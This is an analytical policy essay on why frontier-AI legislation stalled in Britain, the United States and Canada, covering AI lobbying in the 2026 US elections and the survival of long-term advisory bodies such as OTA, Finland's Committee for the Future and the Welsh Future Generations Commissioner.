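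This was a bad bargain for anyone who cared mainly about safety. A testing duty for a handful of companies, several of which already let AISI test their models, now had to wait for the technology and creative industries to agree on copyright, which they did not do. The government preferred to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, which the creative industries strongly opposed. In March 2026 ministers postponed copyright reform too (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

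By then ministers had largely dropped the AI bill. A minister told the Lords in November 2025 that she could not confirm its timing, because governments "do not speculate on legislation" for future sessions (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In December Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers hoped to use existing online safety law against some AI harms instead.

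The official reason had also changed. Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in early 2026 that existing rules should govern the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the government would act if evidence showed a need. Vallance had stated the same principle a year earlier, but had named frontier models as the exception. The principle doesn't explain why the government abandoned a bill meant only for frontier models.

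The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. Keir Starmer left office that summer, and in July a peer asked whether the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, supported leaving AI to existing regulators. The minister talked about regulators' fees and did not answer (Westminster Brief transcript). AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). A bill had still not moved forward in September, though Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for one (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). Burnham has since focused on an international agreement. Alex Sobel's private member's bill to ban superintelligence has no government backing.

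American policy probably did most to stop Britain's AI bill, because the first delay came when the bill was still small enough to pass easily, and the copyright dispute then ended its chances. However, the evidence for American influence is mostly press reports from unnamed sources, and ministers had begun to hedge four months before Trump won. A shortage of parliamentary time is a poor explanation, since the session that opened in July 2024 ran for nearly two years, about twice the usual length. Labour also had the votes, and no general election intervened. Supporters had very little to defend because there was no draft bill or consultation, and *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, lists a missed date for each.

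### Biden's order and Trump's return to testing

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave federal agencies instructions on subjects from civil rights to hiring. Its requirements for AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

Under that part, a company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it. The order did not require a licence or let officials block a release.

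A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress, though an order must be based on some existing legal power. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. To repeal a statute, he would have needed majorities in both chambers, and in practice usually 60 of the 100 senators.

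A formal regulation would have lasted longer than the order. An agency has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons before adopting a regulation, and normally before repealing one. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made companies report every quarter, but had not adopted it when Biden left office.

The parts that survived were mostly voluntary or useful to the new administration. Agencies kept their chief AI officers. The Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up alongside the order, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued to test models under agreements with companies.

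The 2024 election was the main reason Biden's executive order on AI ended. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Some technology investors who disliked the order had supported his campaign, but they needed him to win to get it repealed.

The Trump administration then became interested in seeing models before release, probably because of Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Officials suddenly needed to know what such models could do. No election explains the change. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

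Biden's order required companies to report on tests they had run themselves. Trump's order asks for more in one respect, because it seeks access to the model itself for officials, but that access is voluntary.

In the same month, the Commerce Department also used a much blunter tool, export controls, to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls needed no new law because they rest on statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its results apparently made little difference.

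In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By the autumn the agency's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House also planned to bring three of the center's senior officials under its own direction, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

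Critics of that move told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen at once, and outsiders will find it hard to tell what is happening while the reports stay unpublished.

In the autumn Trump also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways". The administration has not said how it will check that they do. Like the order in June, the accord could end as quickly as it began, under this president or the next.

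### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the American elections of November 2026. Both were built around super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light national rules in place of state laws, while Public First wanted stricter oversight. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

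| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided at the time of the count | 10 |

Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. So this was partly a fight between AI companies, and voters who wanted neither side to have much influence had little choice. Meta planned to spend another $65 million through its own committees on state races (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)).

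Leading the Future's 85% success rate and Public First's 59% measure different things. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Public First chose harder races and spent, on average, more than three times as much per candidate.

Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had done well with it in 2024. The group's advertisements focused on issues that moved local voters, such as immigration or jobs, and often didn't mention AI. It concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. This seemed to work early on, and by April the group was claiming primary wins in Illinois, North Carolina and Texas, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

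The most expensive direct contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The side that spent less won, so the result does not prove the power of the industry's money, although people often treat it as proof. Either attacks on Bores worked much better than praise for him, or voters rejected him for other reasons.

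His defeat also hurt the group that had opposed him. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

The November results were mixed for both sides:

- **South Carolina, Senate.** Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a seat her party expected to hold. Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million on her.
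- **Montana and North Carolina, House.** The Republicans Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost, although Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent more than $500,000 supporting them (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Buckhout was one of its early primary winners.
- **California, House.** Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, won with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had led work on that state's AI law.
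- **Florida, governor.** Byron Donalds won after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

This doesn't show that either side's spending decided the result, since Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections and a backlash against data centres was already under way. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear those voters more than they fear the industry's committees.

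He may be right about what members say in public, but a lobby can block a law in Congress more easily than it can get one passed. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His network therefore needs only 41 senators to block a bill, and they do not have to defend their position very loudly. Wiener and Rutinel can write bills in the House from January, but the Senate must also pass them and the president can veto them.

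### Canada's lapsed act

Canada's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. It was the third part of Bill C-27, which was otherwise about privacy. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, keep records and publish a description of each system. Ministers would have defined "high-impact" later, by regulation.

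The act dealt mainly with harm to individuals, such as injury or financial loss, and was not written to address loss of control. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, which would at least have given it legal authority over the most capable models.

The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and that Parliament was prorogued until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session without an election, and unfinished government bills lapse. MPs can vote to revive them in the next session at the stage they had reached, but not after an election. The new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return, so the bill would have to start again from the beginning.

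After winning the election, the Liberals could have reintroduced the act but chose not to. Their *AI for All* strategy of June 2026 is mostly about growth and AI adoption, and Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* concludes that the act will not return in the near term. Two narrower bills followed the strategy within days.

The first, Bill C-34, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", for example by having a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Bill C-36, the government's third attempt to update its privacy law for business, would make organisations explain significant automated decisions. The same new regulator would enforce both, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst privacy offences (CityNews, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026).

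Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation* describes the split between privacy and AI as deliberate and says interested groups had encouraged it. The split means a dispute over AI can no longer hold up privacy reform, whereas Britain's government joined its AI bill to copyright. Canada has not, however, brought forward a new AI law. Neither bill would make a developer test whether people could lose control of a model.

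According to CityNews' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026), officials expect to need 18 months to set up the regulator, so guidance on "surveillance pricing", where a shop uses personal data to set an individual's price, is unlikely before 2028. That delay is tolerable for pricing rules, but a frontier AI regulator that took as long to set up would start work several model generations behind.

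The Canadian act failed for lack of parliamentary time, but only because the government had not passed it in the previous 31 months. The government was partly to blame for the delay, since it had bundled a vague AI law with a complicated privacy law. It was also unlucky, because it had no majority and a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the Commons in the autumn of 2024. The election mattered less. It removed the chance to revive the bill quickly, but the party that had proposed the act chose not to revive it.

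### What AISI and CAISI have to spend

Britain has no AI law, but it has funded a large AI testing institute through a general election and two changes of prime minister. The Conservative government gave the original Taskforce £100 million in 2023. In the paper that founded the institute that November, the government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election, and the June 2025 spending review set the day-to-day budget of the institute's parent department up to 2028–29.

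Congress gave CAISI $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts AISI's budget at nearly six times CAISI's, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund as part of CAISI's budget. By either ratio, AISI gets something like $80–90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

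If a researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 33 researchers and leave almost nothing for computing. CAISI still has some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

Yearly funding makes hiring harder than one would expect from the total. A manager who knows only this year's budget takes a risk with every permanent job, and a loan is an even worse basis for one. When Congress is late with the budget, agencies usually continue at the previous year's level and cannot start new projects. In autumn 2025 Congress failed to agree even on that, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. A candidate with an offer from an AI company might reasonably take it instead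 of waiting. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI needed money to attract talented people for "tours of duty".

Annual budgets also disrupt research that lasts several years. To measure how fast models are improving, an institute has to give comparable tests to successive generations. If it loses funding for a year, it can't later test the models it missed under the same conditions, because companies withdraw old models. An institute with a one-year budget will find it difficult to promise a university team three years of support.

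Britain has some of these problems too. Vallance told MPs in 2025 that a new government research fund had started with £25 million for one year and would have struggled to spend more in that time. No statute protects AISI, so his department can also move money away from it within a spending review.

CAISI's funding has been fairly steady, but at a level Congress set before Mythos was publicly known. Both parties seem to want more. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said she would have supported that figure. But the bill provides only $20 million.

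FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed an increase to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead blame a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Neither account involves an election or a hostile lobby. Even $20 million would only be permission to spend, because the appropriators decide each year how much an agency receives.

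A statute might help CAISI a little more than extra money, which would not have saved Burns's job or made the White House take CAISI's tests into account. This is because a president can much more easily rename or sideline an office that exists only by a department's decision than one whose duties Congress has set in law. The science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, but it will lapse with the other pending bills if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

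## Public bodies created to think long term

A statute would give CAISI some protection from a president, but the history of older bodies suggests that a law alone isn't enough to keep an office open. The Act of Congress that established the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, but Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993, although it rests only on its parliament's standing orders.

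| Body | Legal basis | Powers | Money and staff | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States | Act of Congress, 1972 | Advised Congress; could demand information from federal agencies | $21.3 million in its last full year; up to 143 employees | Congress, by law or through the yearly budget | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | Parliament's standing orders | Answers the government's report on the future; does not process bills | Four clerks; about €70,000 a year for research | Parliament, by changing its standing orders | Permanent since 2000 |
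| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | Act of the Welsh Assembly, 2015 | Reviews public bodies, which must follow its recommendations or give reasons | About £1.5 million a year | The Welsh parliament, by law | Still at work |
| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | Law passed by the Knesset (parliament), 2001 | Gave opinions on bills and could ask for time to prepare them | A small office inside the Knesset | The Knesset, by law or by not filling the post | Left vacant in 2006, abolished in 2010 |
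| Ombudsman for Future Generations, Hungary | Act of parliament, 2007 | Investigated complaints, joined court cases, told polluters to stop | About 35 staff | Parliament, by law | Became a deputy's post in 2012 |

### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment because presidents had far more scientific advice than it did. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congressional staff who learn about AI models from the companies that sell them have much the same problem.

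A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office, and its chair alternated between the chambers every two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that a study could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board or the director. A committee chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member, but ordinary members could not request a study themselves.

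Staff and contractors at the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gathered the evidence, with panels of experts and interested groups who disagreed with each other. Each report set out options and their drawbacks without recommending any. OTA produced about 750 publications this way, and a full study could take 18 months or more.

The arrangement worked badly at first. By 1977 the first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over OTA, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes the agency's recovery to greater distance from congressional politics. The board stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, kept out of party fights. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

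OTA has the best record of any of these bodies for affecting decisions. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes how Congress considered in 1980 whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace them. OTA found that the markers could help police but raised real concerns about safety and cost, and Congress dropped the idea. The manufacturers had wanted that result, but OTA's analysis meant that legislators didn't have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

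Three years later the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find leakers. OTA concluded that the machines could register stress but couldn't reliably tell lying from other kinds of anxiety. Congress temporarily blocked the plan, and later drew on the same findings when it restricted lie detector tests by private employers. Members who ask for a study of lie detectors probably doubt them already, so OTA may have mostly reinforced an existing view. Still, few advisory reports can be tied this closely to a vote.

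### Why Congress stopped paying

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, accepted that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had done a good job but thought other agencies could do the same studies. Senate Republicans suggested that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, but that service now has trouble keeping up with bill summaries.

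Saving money is a weak explanation by itself, because OTA accounted for less than 1% of Congress's budget. Many Republicans also thought it was biased. Senator Jesse Helms had called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted", while Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, replied that OTA was right that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided.

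The Federation of American Scientists thinks the underlying cause was a lack of demand, since too few members had ever used the office. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of those who answered found OTA very useful and none found it useless. That seems to contradict the Federation's explanation, but committee staff can value an office that most members don't know. Distrust over missile defence helps explain why Republican leaders targeted OTA, and the small number of users helps explain why its defenders, including several senior Republicans, failed to save it.

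Slowness would be a much bigger handicap in studying AI. At the rate AISI estimated in early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month study. OTA's work on slower-moving subjects stayed useful for years. In November 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists, members of Congress turned to a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons.

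### Attempts to bring it back

The 1972 Act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) still stands, so Congress could restart the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that a bill to modernise the office had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican that year, but only 11 co-sponsors two Congresses later. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again.

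Opponents of a revival point to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, and by September 2025 it had published close to 40 technology assessments. It also writes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

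The GAO team is also at risk. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, and its head warned that he would have to curtail technology work. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would make the team permanent in law. The commission also proposes more money, which OTA's experience suggests matters at least as much.

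The latest revival bill dates from 29 October 2026. Its lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the CAISI bill, has joined him. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several changes that answer the old complaints:

- Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days.
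- The board would have to balance formal studies between requests from the two parties as far as practicable, and publish yearly figures on them.
- Scientists from universities and industry could join for up to a year, subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

The first change would create the demand that OTA lacked, but possibly too much of it. Suppose the office had 30 people and each of the 535 members of Congress sent one question a month. Each employee would have to answer about 214 questions a year, nearly one every working day, leaving no time to study what AI might do in 2035.

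The bill also provides no money. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the most recent request was for $6 million. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The bill will almost certainly lapse in early January.

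Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Such an office can therefore be fairly quick.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession that had caught the country unprepared after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Two MPs with university backgrounds lobbied for it. Parliament made it permanent in 2000, over the objections of its powerful Constitutional Law Committee.

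The 17 members of the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future come from the parties in proportion to their seats. Once in each four-year term, the government presents a report on the future, and the committee writes parliament's reply. If the full parliament approves the reply, its resolutions become instructions to the government. Ministers must report every year on what they have done about them, and the instructions stay in force after an election until the committee withdraws them. However, the resolutions are often so general that no single ministry is responsible for them.

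*Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) is based on the committee's documents and interviews with current and former members, chairs and officials. Of the 82 statements the committee gave to other committees between 2000 and 2018, only one was about legislation. The interviewees did not regard the committee as a place to exercise power in the usual sense. Its meetings resemble an academic seminar, and members value the time to learn without party quarrels.

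Most of its influence comes through its members. By the time of the study, four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had served on it. One of them, Juha Sipilä, started policies on subjects he had worked on there. This suggests that the committee shaped policy, but Sipilä may have already cared about those subjects, and future prime ministers have to sit on some committee anyway.

A later study, *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025), handles this problem better by comparing how much the same MPs talked about the future before, during and after their time on the committee. Membership added roughly one future-focused sentence in every 300 spoken in the main chamber. For an MP whose speeches run to 30 sentences, that is one extra sentence every ten speeches. The effect is small, and a change in what MPs say may not affect how they vote.

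The committee took up AI early. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, it published *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022), a book on what AI could do and where it was heading. The book includes a written conversation between the committee and two characters generated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model (summary, *AI solutions now and in the future*, 2022). The committee has since used AI for its own forecasting, in a 272-page study of humanoid robots and in *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 emerging technologies.

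In 2026 the committee held a hearing on the threats and opportunities of AI, with witnesses from Finland's cybersecurity centre, a European centre on hybrid threats and the University of Helsinki. Its chair, Anna Kontula, then told parliament on 27 May that preparing for AI was necessary and urgent. She named inequality, disruption to jobs and hostile influence as dangers, but not loss of control. It is hard to trace any Finnish law or budget decision on AI to the committee's work.

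The same debate was more promising on timing. The committee wanted officials to finish their broad analysis of the future before each election, so that parties could use it when they negotiate a government programme. It now arrives too late for that. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo supported the change and said he would have valued such a paper in his own negotiations. He was more cautious about the committee's other main request, a law on responsibility to future generations, which he called at least worth examining (Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026)).

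### Wales, Israel and Hungary

The Welsh commissioner has more power than the Finnish committee. The 2015 Act requires public bodies, including the Welsh government, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to publish its reasons, but the commissioner can't overrule it. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a single term of seven years, longer than any one parliament.

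The most cited example of the office's influence is the cancellation of a £1.4 billion relief motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the road, and First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it in 2019 against the advice of a planning inspector. Drakeford said that cost was a sufficient reason, and that he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. Howe's arguments may have strengthened the environmental case, but the road would have been cancelled without it.

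The Future Generations Commissioner can question how a Welsh council or hospital uses an AI system, but the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 gives the office no power over the companies that build frontier models.

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on bills that affected future generations and ask for enough time to prepare his opinion, which gave him some ability to delay a bill. Members of the Knesset came to resent the interference and objected to the cost. They did not appoint a successor when his five-year term ended.

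Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, dealt mainly with the environment and could take part in court cases. After a new government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution, parliament merged the separate ombudsmen into a single office. A deputy still represents future generations, but has fewer staff and depends on the main ombudsman for the strongest legal steps. Fülöp's powers may have made him unpopular, but the merger affected other ombudsmen too, so it is weak evidence that governments retaliate against bodies like his.

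### Proposals for new bodies

The philosopher Tyler John has reviewed about 40 ideas for making governments less short-sighted. In his talk, he picks out three as ready to try, and he also defends them in a paper with William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism.

- **Research institutes inside government.** They would study the long-term effects of policies and keep records of who supported what and how it turned out. Singapore has one in the prime minister's office.
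- **Posterity impact assessments.** Officials would have to estimate a bill's effects on later generations, as they already do for the environment. A British private member's bill from Lord Bird would have required a 25-year assessment or an explanation of why there was none. John would prefer no time limit, because politicians could push costs into year 26.
- **Futures assemblies.** Citizens chosen by lot, in proportions that match the population, would hear experts and advise on long-term questions. They would serve short, well-paid terms and never face an election.

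John and MacAskill's paper adds a bolder idea, a second chamber of parliament chosen by lot to represent future generations.

John expects research institutes to be cheap and relatively nonpartisan, since researchers are "just getting information". OTA was cheap, but the row over missile defence shows that information becomes a partisan issue when it contradicts a president's favourite project. An institute that reported that AI companies could not control their models would face the same problem. His idea for an archive is a good one, because voters give little credit for prevention and a record might help them see who deserves it.

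Impact assessments suit AI less well. An official can estimate what a road will do to a wetland, but AI experts disagree about whether disaster is months or decades away, or coming at all. An assessment with no time limit would mostly record the assumptions of whoever wrote it. It could also become routine paperwork, or delay the safety laws its supporters want.

A futures assembly could at least hear that disagreement. But whoever picks the experts can steer the result, as they can in a closed briefing. Publishing the sessions would make the assembly easier to check.

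### Advice that governments ignore, and vetoes that voters can't remove

All of John's preferred reforms are mainly advisory, though he would like courts or public sanctions to enforce the impact assessments. Critics of advisory bodies can point to Finland, where some very good committee reports have had no effect. Oras Tynkkynen, who supports the committee, acknowledges in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism in politics* that some MPs consider it second tier and that most Finns don't know what it does.

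A body that could block laws would get more attention, but it would be hard to justify. Future people can't elect, correct or dismiss their representatives, so someone alive today has to decide what they would want. What they would want on AI is far from obvious. One representative might want to stop superintelligence because it could kill everyone, while another might want it sooner because it could cure diseases for everyone born afterwards.

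Defenders of such powers answer that democracies already let courts and central banks overrule or ignore a majority. But judges apply a written text, and a central bank's failure to meet its inflation target is visible within a couple of years, whereas nobody could show that a guardian had been wrong about 2100 until it was much too late to correct the mistake.

The Welsh rule, under which a public body has to follow a recommendation or explain in public why not, seems the best compromise. Elected politicians still make the decision, but they can't ignore the advice without saying why. The 2018 EU expert group and California's working group had no right to such a response.

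### Which bodies last

The legal form of these bodies does not predict survival well. OTA, the Israeli commission and the Hungarian ombudsman all had statutes. The Finnish committee and AISI have no statutes of their own, and AISI has lasted under three prime ministers.

Being harmless seems to help more. Koskimaa and Raunio found that a simple rule change could abolish the Finnish committee, but that nobody has a reason to propose one because the committee doesn't threaten MPs, parties or other committees. Few politicians want to say publicly that the future is unimportant. The committee is also made up of MPs, so some MPs would always miss it. OTA's board gave 12 of the 535 members of Congress a similar stake.

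Costing little to run may also protect a body from abolition. Closing the Finnish committee would save almost nothing, whereas OTA had its own budget line, which Congress could delete in one vote.

These cases do not establish a rule about which bodies survive. OTA could not block anything and still closed, while its German counterpart survived. The Welsh commissioner can embarrass ministers and is still there, but Labour, which passed the Act, led the Welsh government throughout the office's first ten years, so that record does not show whether the office would survive a government that disliked it.

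Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another, since the countries differ in their parties and constitutions, among other things. These cases are well known partly because the bodies lasted a long time or ended dramatically, and the pattern might be different among forgotten committees. A better study would list every such body created by a parliament, including the obscure ones, and compare how long each lasted with its initial powers and budget. Because an office can survive most easily by challenging nobody, the study would also need to record which decisions each body changed.
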